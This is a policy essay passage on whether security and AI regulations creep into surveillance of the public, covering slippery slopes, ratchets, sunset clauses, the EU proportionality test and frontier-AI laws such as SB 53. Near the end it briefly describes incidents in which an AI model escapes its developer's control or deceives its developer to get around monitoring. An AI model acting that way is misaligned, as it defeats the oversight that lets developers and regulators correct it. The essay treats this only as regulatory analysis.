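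That result should make people cautious about assuming that every temporary power becomes permanent, but it doesn't measure how often security powers do. The study covers laws on every subject, and one of Israel's temporary laws let hunters reduce the crow population. Security measures may last longer. Kotler Hadari (2020), in *The political turmoil*, noted that the Knesset had renewed the 1948 state of emergency every year since. In 2020 the Knesset let the security service track phones for 21 days to fight Covid-19, and later extended the power into January 2021. Expiry on time also doesn't rule out expansion, since officials can misuse a power before it ends. The journal version of the study, *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (2018), describes a "dearth of empirical studies" on how legislatures use temporary laws.

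### What counts as a similar power

The second premise, that the AI rule creates a similar power, depends on what the rule is compared with. The imaginary Training Register resembles the Section 215 phone-records programme in that both make companies give the government information for the sake of security. But the register lists a few companies' training runs rather than millions of people's calls, so aircraft certification is a closer match. If the Act also makes cloud providers keep records on every customer, that part does resemble the phone-records programme.

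Forecasts for the whole Act can thus vary with the precedent chosen, from alarming if a critic picks Section 215 to reassuring if a sponsor picks aircraft regulation. It is better to forecast each provision separately and ask how it would come to be expanded.

### Volokh's slippery slopes

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh examined how one decision can lead to another in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He defines a slippery slope as a case where decision A, which someone may like, materially raises the probability that other people will bring about decision B, which that person opposes. The risk depends on whether later voters, judges and legislators will draw a sensible line between A and B, not on whether such a line can be drawn.

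His main example is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation. He describes six ways this might happen, and each has a counterpart in AI regulation.

| Mechanism | From gun registration to confiscation | From an AI register to wider monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Changed attitudes | People come to see owning a gun as a privilege that the state grants | People come to see access to computing power as a privilege |
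| Tolerance of small steps | Each new rule seems too minor to fight | The threshold falls from 10^26 operations to 10^25 and then 10^24, and the form gets longer |
| Political momentum | Supporters of gun control look like winners and find it easier to persuade legislators | The register's sponsors use their victory to promote a licensing bill |
| Political power | Fewer people buy guns, so fewer voters oppose confiscation | Small developers close, so fewer companies oppose the next rule |
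| Lowered cost | Police know which houses to search | Officials can search customer records that already exist |
| Help from another legal rule | An entry in the register may justify a search warrant | Investigators can often get records from a company more easily than from a person's home |

Volokh found only the last two fairly plausible for guns. They also seem the most worrying for AI, but only where a rule creates records about people. A list of a dozen frontier developers makes it easier to pressure those developers, which is a risk of overreach, but it doesn't make it easier to watch the public.

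The lower thresholds in the table are harder to interpret. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so a regulator may have to lower the threshold just to keep covering equally dangerous models. A critic would have better evidence of creep if the threshold fell faster than the computation needed for those abilities, or if the regulator started asking for information unrelated to dangerous abilities.

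Some experimental evidence supports the effect on attitudes. In *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020) asked 1,206 Israelis about a policy that would let interrogators use physical force on Jewish Israeli terrorism suspects. When the researchers described the policy as new, 59.2 percent approved, compared with 74.8 percent when they said it was already in force. Whether it had been in force for six months or five years made no significant difference.

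The researchers interpret this as a bias towards the status quo, though they acknowledge that some people may have assumed the policy had worked. *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy blog that reprints part of Volokh's article, describes the same habit of inferring that an existing rule probably has sound reasons behind it. But the experiment is about keeping a policy and doesn't test whether people would accept its use for something new.

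Volokh also describes an "enforcement need" slope, which may be the most likely kind for AI. If companies evade the Training Register by splitting their training among rented computers, legislators have to choose between a rule that doesn't work and a more intrusive one. Some who would never have voted for customer checks at the start may prefer them to an ineffective law. Sponsors could reduce this risk by explaining at the start how they expect to catch evaders, so that legislators can judge the whole scheme at once.

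Even when one policy follows another, it is hard to show that the first caused the second. Volokh notes that gun confiscation eventually followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but admits that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it. Another of his examples, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments*, comes from Princeton, New Jersey. In 1993 an official of the health commission there said that its action on cigarette machines was no "slippery slope" towards a total ban on smoking in public places. The commission later adopted such a ban, but opinion was turning against smoking across the country, and the ban might have come anyway.

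The first step can also make the second less likely. Volokh suggests that gun registration might energize gun owners, or disappoint voters who expected it to work. Something similar happened in 2026, when the shutdown of Anthropic's models and the secret framework that followed led groups on the left and right to campaign together for disclosure.

A legislator therefore needs to know how much the rule changes the chance of a bad outcome. Suppose, using invented figures, that widespread monitoring of AI users has a 30 percent chance of starting within ten years if the register passes and a 25 percent chance if it fails. The register then adds five percentage points of risk, and a critic who blames it for all thirty is exaggerating. Five points might still be too many if the monitoring would be terrible and the register does little good.

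Volokh also worries that people may reject a useful rule because they fear what will come after it, even when most of them like the rule itself. He suggests firm constitutional limits, which let people accept a small restriction without fearing a large one, and compromises in which each side gains something. For instance, Congress could pair a register of AI models with a ban on agencies buying Americans' personal data from brokers.

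### Higgs's ratchet

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs offered a broader theory, known as the ratchet effect. According to a summary by the Mises Institute, a libertarian publisher, Higgs argued that government grows during wars and depressions and shrinks afterwards, "but not to the same level as before". Each crisis therefore starts with a larger government than the last.

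In AI policy, a ratchet would begin when a frightening incident led officials to impose emergency controls. They would later lift most of the controls but keep some. The events of June 2026 fit this pattern, since Lutnick lifted his restrictions on Anthropic's models but kept the company's reporting commitments and the option of restoring the restrictions. But one episode can't establish a trend, and the government might have demanded more from AI developers even without a crisis, because their models were becoming better at hacking.

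The economist Tyler Cowen raised the same kind of objection to Higgs. In a passage that Econlib (2014) quotes, he points out that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were also growing before 1914. Crises may have sped up a change that had other causes.

Higgs argues that economists look for the ratchet in too few places. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he discusses Henry Stimson, whose career in government linked the American imperialists of the early twentieth century with the managers of the Cold War, many of whom had worked for him. People who learned to use emergency powers in a crisis can remain after the powers have gone. This is plausible, and it applies to the officials who improvised the AI controls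 of 2026, but it is much harder to measure than spending. Novak (2025), in *Endogenous Ratcheting*, reviews more recent evidence for the theory, but this evidence also concerns the size of the public sector, not surveillance.

Powers that governments gain in a crisis can also shrink again. When Section 215 expired in March 2020, the FBI's power to demand business records went back to the narrow version from before 2001, except for older investigations. Higgs's theory also gives some support to AI safety rules. If crises make governments grow, a modest rule that prevents an AI disaster also prevents the panicked legislation that would follow. An opponent of strong government could support the rule for that reason, provided it makes a disaster less likely.

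### Powers that ended or stayed narrow

Britain's Identity Cards Act 2006 created a national register to hold people's fingerprints, addresses and other details, including records of when their identity was checked. The government wanted it to fight terrorism, crime, illegal working and benefit fraud, so its purposes were broad from the start. Both main opposition parties promised to scrap the scheme. They formed a coalition in May 2010, repealed the Act that December and had the register's hard drives destroyed two months later. Only about 15,000 people had cards by then, and no large public service depended on them. The coalition kept a separate scheme of biometric permits for foreign residents. In September 2025, a Labour government announced plans for a new digital identity.

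Total Information Awareness was shut down less completely. The Pentagon's research agency began the project in 2002 to look for signs of terrorism in enormous collections of travel, financial, medical and other records. After a public outcry, Congress ended its funding in September 2003 but let intelligence agencies keep some of the tools for use against foreigners. *National Journal* reported in 2006 that work on those tools had continued at the NSA under new code names.

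Chemical weapons inspections are a better example of a power that stayed narrow. Since 1997, inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have visited military sites and ordinary chemical plants. Under the treaty's confidentiality annex, they must request only the information they need and sign secrecy agreements. One state can demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of another, but the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, as long as it tries to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. No state demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first quarter-century, which may show that the power is restrained or that it is too awkward to use.

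The inspectors' organization gained a new power in 2018, when member states voted 82 to 24 to let it name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. This expansion was openly legislated and served the treaty's original aim. Without such safeguards, inspections can be seriously misused. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military.

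These examples have the same selection problem as the scandals, since they are famous for having ended or stayed narrow. They disprove the claim that security powers always grow, but they don't show how often powers grow.

### What makes expansion more likely

Comparing the two groups of cases suggests some conditions that affect whether expansion occurs. These are hypotheses because there are so few cases, but most also follow from one of Volokh's mechanisms.

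Stored data about identifiable people seems to matter most, because it is easy to reuse for new purposes. The FBI could search for thousands of political donors in an afternoon because the messages were already in its system. Chemical inspectors can't do anything comparable with a report on a plant's storage tanks. Singapore's contact-tracing app falls in between, since it stored personal data but soon deleted it.

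Broad legal wording is more dangerous when outside checks are weak. British council officials could watch people to prevent "crime", and at first needed only a colleague's approval. Requiring a magistrate's approval or listing the specific crimes that justified surveillance might have reduced the danger. Secrecy makes both problems worse, because outsiders can't see how officials interpret the wording.

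Whether a power expands also depends partly on how well the people it affects can resist. Asylum seekers had no vote when the EU widened access to their fingerprints, while chemical companies had lawyers and lobbyists and took part in the discussions that shaped the inspection rules. Large AI developers are more like the chemical companies, so they will organize against rules that affect only them. Their customers are in a weaker position, because a company that fights hard to protect its model's design may readily hand over a customer's records.

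A power is also easier to end before agencies depend on it. Identity cards were hardly in use when Parliament scrapped them. Section 702 had existed for eighteen years when it lapsed. NPR's *A key US spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) reported the government's claim that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relied on it. Such dependence may show that a power is valuable, but it also gives officials a reason to defend parts of it that are not valuable.

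By these standards, the basic Training Register is fairly unlikely to turn into surveillance of the public, though vague wording could still let officials bully developers. A permanent, searchable file of every cloud customer is much more likely to turn into surveillance, even if the same sincere people wrote both provisions.

### How well sunset clauses work

Many critics would accept a risky power if it came with a sunset clause. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, explains why. A permanent American law stays in force until Congress repeals it, and a president who likes the power can veto the repeal, which Congress can override only with a two-thirds majority in both chambers. With a sunset clause, the power expires unless Congress renews it. The government therefore has to persuade legislators to keep it, and may have to reveal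 how it has used it.

Legislatures have often renewed security powers with little thought. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* recounts that Congress made all but three of the PATRIOT Act's expiring provisions permanent at their first major renewal. In December 2009 it briefly extended the remaining three in a defence spending bill. In Britain, according to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*, only four members of the House of Lords spoke in the 2003 debate on renewing indefinite detention for foreign terrorism suspects, including the minister who proposed the renewal. PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* reports that the House of Commons approved without debate a 2016 renewal of powers to restrict terrorism suspects.

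Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that sunset clauses can do harm because worried legislators vote for a harsh law on the grounds that it is temporary, then renew it without a serious review when it is due to expire. Kotler Hadari reports that members of the Knesset have openly said they would support a law as temporary that they would oppose as permanent.

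The Israeli experiments give this argument partial support. When Motsenok and colleagues asked people about a single version of the interrogation policy, approval was about the same whether it was temporary or permanent. But roughly 11 percent of those who rejected it then accepted a shorter version. In another experiment, where people saw all the options together, 43.8 percent chose a temporary policy, 17.5 percent chose a permanent one and 38.7 percent rejected the policy. About 61 percent therefore approved some version, close to the 59 percent who had approved the new policy in the first experiment. The temporary options may have attracted some people who would otherwise have approved a permanent policy, as well as some who would have rejected it, which would be a benefit of sunset clauses.

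Sunset clauses have had an effect when the public knew how officials were using a power. Congress renewed Section 215 seven times before it banned bulk collection in 2015. A post on Just Security argued that the reform needed both the approaching deadline and Edward Snowden's disclosures. The history fits that view, since the earlier deadlines passed without reform while the programme was secret.

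The lapse of Section 702 in June 2026 shows how much also depends on political luck. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Republican defections had defeated five-year and 18-month extensions in April, and that the House then passed a 45-day extension by 261 votes to 111. The law later lost Democratic support in the dispute over Trump's choice of intelligence chief. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires Because Donald Trump Tried To Tie It* (2026) also blamed Trump's attempt to link the renewal to a voting bill. Neither dispute was mainly about whether the searches were justified, and neither would have affected the law without a sunset clause. The clause allowed a mixed group of opponents to block renewal, which privacy advocates alone had never had the power to do.

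A surveillance power may also remain in use after it expires. Section 215's sunset clause exempted investigations that had begun before the deadline. In Lawfare's *On the Oddity of the Patriot Act Sunset Provisions*, former Senate lawyer Michael Davidson explains that the court could have kept issuing orders to phone companies for as long as one old investigation stayed open. A sunset clause also doesn't prevent function creep before the deadline or, unless the law requires it, delete the data that officials have already collected.

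A sunset clause in an AI law would therefore need other safeguards alongside it. Bar-Siman-Tov, in Kotler Hadari's article, proposes that every temporary law require a review of its effects, so that legislators have facts before they vote. Motsenok and colleagues suggest requiring a larger majority for an extension. That would make thoughtless renewal harder, but it would also let a minority end a power that is working well. A simpler reform would be to require a separate vote on any extension, because legislators who might vote against a surveillance power find it much harder to do so when the same bill covers soldiers' pay. Congress extended Section 702 through a defence bill in December 2023, and Baratta reported that its supporters hoped to revive it the same way in 2026.

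## How to test a provision for surveillance

Readers should test a bill one provision at a time, because the same bill can create both a harmless register and a file on every cloud customer. This mostly means finding the right text and asking plain questions about it.

### Find the text and its status

The operative text is the set of clauses that create duties and powers. Titles, press releases and preambles create neither. The Data Retention Directive, a 2006 EU law, made phone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications. In its preamble, EU legislators wrote that the directive "does not go beyond what is necessary", but the EU's top court later held that it did. Even an operative clause may do less than it seems to. For instance, the ban on mandatory licensing in Trump's June 2026 order limited only how officials could interpret one section of the order.

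A reader also needs to know whether the provision is in force. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 passed, so a bill quoted in an argument is probably not in force. Virginia's legislature passed a bill on biased AI systems, but the governor vetoed it. Colorado enacted a similar law in May 2024, but its main provisions had still not taken effect by March 2026. Federal judges have blocked laws against election deepfakes in California and Hawaii because the laws were broad enough to threaten parody and satire. The legislature's website usually has the latest version of a bill and its history, but a court order may appear only in news reports or legal databases.

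### Nine questions about the text

The Data Retention Directive is a good law to practise on, because judges later examined most of it in detail.

1. Who must act? The directive bound companies that offered phone and internet services to the public. Curl and Rozenshtein divide the AI industry into seven groups, from chip makers and cloud providers to model developers and end users. A duty to test a model rarely involves personal data, while a duty to check customers usually does.
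2. Whose data must they collect? The directive covered every subscriber and registered user, whether or not the police suspected them of anything.
3. Do the data identify people? Companies had to keep names, addresses, phone numbers, internet addresses and the place where each mobile call began. Even for anonymous prepaid phones, they had to record when and where someone first activated the service. The directive did not let them keep the content of messages.
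4. Who holds the data? The companies did, and they could store it outside the EU. This kept the records out of police computers until someone asked for them, but it also gave hackers something to steal.
5. Who may see the data, and on what authority? "Competent national authorities" could see it in "specific cases". Each country decided which authorities those were and whether they needed a judge's approval.
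6. How long does the holder keep the data? Each country chose a period between six months and two years.
7. What other uses does the law allow? The stated purpose was to fight serious crime, but no clause strictly confined the police to that purpose once they had the records.
8. Who can widen the definitions or thresholds? Each country could decide for itself which crimes were serious. In an AI bill, the equivalent might be a clause that lets an agency lower the compute threshold without a new vote.
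9. What review, penalties and end date apply? Each country had to appoint an independent authority to supervise data security, and had to punish unlawful access. The directive had no end date. Where a law has one, legislators may already have moved it. The EU's temporary rules on scanning private messages now run until 2028, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

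A provision that requires no data about identifiable people usually has no surveillance built in, though officials may still use it to overreach. The exception is a rule, such as Lutnick's nationality ban, that a company can follow only by collecting such data or shutting down its service.

### The proportionality test

The nine answers describe an intrusion. European courts use the proportionality test to decide whether it is justified. One source of the test is Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It lets authorities interfere only "in accordance with the law" and where this is "necessary in a democratic society" for aims such as national security or preventing crime, as set out in the European Court of Human Rights factsheet *Personal data protection*. Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a similar rule and adds that a measure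 must respect the essence of the right and "genuinely" serve an aim of general interest.

Lawyers usually divide the test into five steps. They are easiest to follow with an example, such as the clause in the imaginary Training Register Act that required cloud providers to keep records on all their customers so that officials could find hidden training runs.

**Lawfulness.** A published law must authorize the intrusion clearly enough for people to foresee when it applies, and must protect them against abuse. A clause that let officials inspect customer records "as they see fit" would fail. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk but ruled against Britain's system. *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (Voorhoof, 2021) lists three flaws in that system: no independent body authorized the interception, warrant applications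 did not set out the categories of search terms, and analysts could use search terms linked to a particular person without prior internal approval.

**Legitimate aim.** The clause would pass this step easily because finding dangerous AI projects is a matter of public safety. Nearly every security law passes it. A law would fail if its stated aim were proven to be a pretext, but such proof is rare.

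**Suitability.** The measure has to help achieve its aim, though it need not work every time. Customer records would probably reveal some hidden runs even if some evaders rented computers abroad. Courts ask for little evidence of suitability. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) quotes a 2024 case in which the European Court of Human Rights had "no doubt" that phone records could help the police, although no empirical data had shown it.

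A measure fails the **necessity** test if a less intrusive one would serve the aim about as well. If a good AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, it would take about 8,000 years to reach the Act's threshold of 10^26 operations. Someone who rents one chip for a day does about a three-millionth of that work, so officials have little need to know who that person is. A less intrusive version of the Act could cover only customers who rent at least 100 chips. To reach the threshold while staying just below that limit, an evader would need about a thousand accounts for a month, and a provider might notice the pattern without identifying every small customer.

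EDRi (2019), a network of European digital rights groups, argues that legislators should first assess how well existing measures work. Giovanni Buttarelli, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, said in *Privacy-friendly policymaking made easier* (EDPS, 2017) that legislators "must be able to demonstrate" that a limit on privacy is absolutely necessary.

**Balance.** Even a necessary measure may restrict rights more than its benefits justify. EDPS (2020) recommends judging the intrusion by how many people the measure affects, what data it covers and for how long, and whether the data would allow precise conclusions about someone's private life. A list of forty large customers' contact details is a minor intrusion by all of these criteria, but a five-year log of what every customer ran on the machines is a serious one, and might be excessive even if it were the only way to find the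 last few evaders.

American courts have no single equivalent. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial, because they share those numbers with the phone company. The Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), under which the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a week or more of a phone's past locations. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it held that hotels must have a chance to seek neutral review before handing guest registers to the police. The hotels did not dispute that the city could require them to keep the registers.

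The closest American equivalent to the necessity step is strict scrutiny in free-speech law, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. This test applies to many restrictions based on what people say. A rule that makes companies keep records on everyone, without restricting speech, might therefore fail in Europe for covering too many people but survive in the United States.

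### Why the Data Retention Directive failed

EU governments pressed for common rules on communications records after the Madrid train bombings of 2004 and the London bombings of 2005. Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, challenged the resulting directive in August 2006, on the basis that it owned a mobile phone. More than 11,000 people brought a similar case in Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided both cases together in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014).

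The judges first considered how serious the intrusion was. Even without the content of messages, the records could reveal where people lived, how they moved and whom they knew. Keeping such records on "practically the entire European population" was likely to make people feel they were under constant surveillance. Because the intrusion was so serious, the judges allowed legislators less discretion than usual.

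| Feature of the directive | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies did not keep the content of messages and had to follow some security rules | Essence of the rights | Passed |
| It aimed to fight serious crime and terrorism | Legitimate aim | Passed |
| The records gave investigators extra leads, although some people could avoid leaving any | Suitability | Passed |
| It covered everyone, with no required link to crime and no exception for professional secrecy | Necessity | Failed |
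| It set no common test for which crimes justified access, and required no prior approval from a court or independent body | Necessity | Failed |
| It set a range of 6 to 24 months, with no distinction between kinds of data and no objective criteria for choosing | Necessity | Failed |
| Companies could consider cost when choosing security measures, did not have to destroy the data irreversibly, and could store it outside the EU | Safeguards against abuse | Failed |

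The CJEU accepted that fighting serious crime was "of the utmost importance" but held that this aim alone did not make the directive necessary. It declared the whole directive invalid without a separate balancing step.

The judges listed these faults together and did not say whether any one of them would have been enough, so governments could still argue that strict rules on access would make mass retention lawful. *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025) explains that the court ruled out this argument in 2016, at least for fighting crime, when it held that national laws could not require companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for that purpose.

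A narrower measure existed, the "quick freeze", in which the police order a company to preserve records it already holds for its own purposes, such as billing. Governments object that companies keep different records for different periods, so the useful ones may have been deleted before the police learn of a crime. The objection is fair, but it supports a short retention period better than a two-year one.

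Whether mass retention works is still uncertain. Researchers for the European Commission reported in 2020 that police forces could not provide reliable figures on how often retained records had been decisive. The 2026 briefing by Mildebrath and González Vidal describes a newer study of 11 EU countries between 2000 and 2019, which found that crime fell, but not until at least a year after retention began. Crime apparently fell because people felt watched and were deterred, rather than because of more arrests and prosecutions. If that is right, the policy's benefit comes from the same feeling of constant surveillance that the judges counted as a harm. That would help the policy pass the suitability step but make it harder to weigh its benefits against its harms.

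The EU has not replaced the directive. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), reported in July that the Commission had not yet published the impact assessment it had planned to finish by March.

### Purpose limitation

The question about other uses needs the most care, because a promise to use data for only one purpose is hard to enforce. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organization must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. To judge whether a new purpose is compatible, it considers how closely the purposes are related, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, and how the new use could affect people. For example, a cloud provider that has a customer's address for billing may use it to warn them of a security breach,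 but selling the address to the customer's employer would probably be incompatible.

In cases about communications records, the CJEU ranks governments' purposes by importance. As the 2025 briefing by Mildebrath and González Vidal explains, a government may order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data only against a genuine threat to national security, and only for a limited time. To fight serious crime, it may order them to keep targeted records, such as those from a particular area or about particular people. It may require companies to keep basic identity data for investigating any crime. Officials can use traffic and location records only for the purpose that justified keeping them or for a more important one. For example, they could use records kept to fight serious crime to investigate terrorism, but not shoplifting.

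The ranking depends on someone checking claims made under the top category. In France, the public prosecutor has affirmed a threat to national security continuously since 1994, and the country's highest courts have accepted this as grounds for general retention. One scholar cited in the 2026 briefing calls this practice "creatively exploiting" the exception. A terrorist threat can last for decades, but if it justifies permanent retention, the rule that retention must be temporary has little effect.

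A useful purpose clause names a narrow purpose, such as "finding unreported training runs", rather than "public safety". It binds every agency that receives the data and overrides other laws that would let officials demand the data, such as the one that gave Singapore's police access to TraceTogether data. It also sets a consequence for forbidden uses, such as requiring courts to exclude the resulting evidence.

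A clause can look strict but have exceptions that weaken it. The American Privacy Act of 1974, for example, generally bars federal agencies from disclosing someone's records without consent, but allows disclosure for a "routine use" compatible with the purpose for which the records were collected. Agencies publish their own lists of routine uses, so a reader has to check those lists as well as the statute.

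A pending case concerns whether technical safeguards can help make general data retention lawful. Belgium adopted a new retention law in 2022, after courts struck down its two previous ones. The law lets companies decide in some circumstances which data to keep and whether to keep them longer. In September 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU court, proposed that it reject parts of the law, according to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). But he also suggested that governments could require general retention, under strict conditions, if companies stored each kind of data behind a "genuinely watertight separation" so that nobody could combine them into a profile.

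Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, object that this would weaken a principle the court has upheld since 2014, that keeping the data is an intrusion even if nobody looks at them. Separation would help by making casual searches harder, but legislators could later order companies to join the files. That risk wouldn't exist if the records had never been kept. The Advocate General's opinion doesn't bind the judges, who had not ruled by late November.

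### What the text cannot reveal

Answering all nine questions won't show how officials interpret the law in secret, what they ask for informally or what they do with the records. Practice can differ from the law for years. Eleven years after *Digital Rights Ireland*, Cullen International's *Update on national data retention laws in Europe* (2025) found that nearly all of the 18 European countries it surveyed still required general retention. Only Belgium, Denmark and the UK provided for targeted retention. Berthélémy and Lund, who are campaigners, say that Belgium's criteria cover almost the whole country, but anyone can check this by plotting the criteria on a map.

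A secret interpretation of a law is the hardest thing to check, because the evidence is usually classified. A leak revealed how the surveillance court had interpreted Section 215. Leaked documents can settle such a question, but the leaker chooses what the public sees and may leave out the safeguards. A statute can reduce the need for leaks. Since 2015, American law has required the government to review the surveillance court's significant rulings for public release.

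Informal pressure doesn't appear in a statute either. Reading the voluntary order of June 2026 would not have told anyone that officials would soon approve OpenAI's customers one by one. The public learned that from OpenAI's statement and reporters' sources. A lawsuit can reveal more, because a court can make officials produce documents they would rather withhold. Anthropic's case against the Pentagon made them produce Emil Michael's risk memo.

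But when surveillance is secret, it is difficult to get a court to hear a challenge. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court refused to hear the claims of lawyers, journalists and human rights groups against Section 702 because they could not show that the government was certain to intercept their messages. Digital Rights Ireland, by contrast, only had to own a phone to bring its case. The absence of successful lawsuits is therefore weak evidence that an American surveillance power is harmless.

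Audits and official statistics are the best evidence of everyday practice. An auditor with access to search logs can find misuse that its victims don't know about, as reviewers did at the FBI. The annual reports on delayed-notice searches show which crimes the police use them to investigate, but not whether each search was justified. Companies' transparency reports show how often governments ask for data, but US law lets companies report national security orders only in ranges, such as 0 to 499. The reports also leave out any access that the companies don't know about.

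A lack of reported misuse is good evidence that officials have kept to the rules if an independent body with full access to the logs has carried out five audits and found no violations, but not if the agency keeps no logs and has merely reported no misuse for five years.

### From findings to verdicts

The same provision can earn more than one of these verdicts, or none.

| Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|
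| The rule requires data about identifiable people, or nobody can comply without collecting them | Built-in surveillance, which may still be proportionate |
| A narrower rule would serve the aim about as well | Regulatory overreach, whether or not the rule involves personal data |
| Officials use a power that the law does not give them | Regulatory overreach |
| The holder keeps personal data for years, and officials can add new uses without a vote | A risk of function creep, but not proof of it |
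| Records show that officials gradually put the data to a new purpose | Function creep; if the rules clearly forbade the use, plain abuse |
| A clause does nothing for the stated aim, and the sponsors refuse to delete it without giving another good reason | Some evidence of pretext |

People often argue about a bill without testing its provisions this way. Some quote its title as if it described the contents. The PATRIOT Act's title mentions terrorism, but most of the delayed-notice searches under it concern drugs. Critics also keep quoting drafts after the sponsors have changed them. Trump, for example, dropped the plan for 90-day reviews before signing his order, so it would be a mistake to criticize the signed order for them.

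Knowing a sponsor's motive is an equally poor substitute for reading the provision's text. The EU judges accepted that legislators wanted to fight serious crime but still struck down the directive.

A rule that applies only to companies can still enable surveillance of the public, so defenders can't rule out surveillance by pointing out that a rule applies only to companies. The Data Retention Directive imposed its record-keeping duties only on companies, but the records covered almost everyone in the EU.

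## Safety rules for AI developers

The main laws governing developers of frontier models are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and part of the EU's AI Act. Like the Data Retention Directive, they impose duties on companies, but they require documents about models instead of records about customers. Some of their minor clauses could still let personal data reach officials, and a bill now before Congress would let more of it through.

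### What the three laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, and is of a kind the law lists, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Smaller developers above the compute threshold only have to publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

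Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the confidential documents. Large developers send it a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All covered developers must also report "critical safety incidents", such as a death caused by loss of control of a model. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, none of which concerns users. The law gives officials no power to inspect a model or enter a company's offices, but the state's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation.

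New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats most of SB 53 but gives developers less time to report incidents. It also creates a register of large developers, which may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that names their contact staff and main owners. For a privately held company, the main owners are everyone who has owned 5 percent or more at any time in the past five years. The people named are therefore investors and employees, not users.

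The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that RAISE covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, while SB 53 has no explicit territorial limit. This difference matters little for any model that New Yorkers can use.

The EU's AI Act gives officials more power. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and protect it against theft. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, run its own tests and ask for source code. The Commission can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

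| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Safety framework; a report with each model | The same, plus a list of registered developers | Summary of training data; a list of the models |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
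| Inspection | No specific power | No specific power | Documents, tests of the model, source code |
| Users' personal data | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Who can widen it | The legislature | The state office, by adding reporting duties | The Commission, by changing the threshold or designating more models |

The three laws don't require surveillance of users, because a developer could comply with all of them without holding any data about its users. For example, a company that publishes its model's files for anyone to download never learns who runs them, but it can still write a framework, test the model and report any incident it hears about.

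### Where users' data could enter

An incident report may still name a user. If someone used a model's advice to release a nerve agent and killed 60 people, an honest report would probably name the attacker, and few people would object.

The privacy risk is more worrying when the user has done nothing wrong. SB 53 also counts it as an incident if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a model did this while working on a customer's accounts, the best evidence would be the session log, which would contain the customer's files. A "short and plain statement" would not have to include the log, but officials investigating the incident might ask for it, and a company that wanted to look cooperative might hand it over.

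SB 53 lets Cal OES or the attorney general pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. That list doesn't include the privacy of people named in the report. New York's office may share reports with other government bodies "at their discretion", and may consider the same four risks but doesn't have to. Both states require anonymized figures in their annual reports, so legislators apparently gave more thought to privacy in what the public would see than in what other agencies would.

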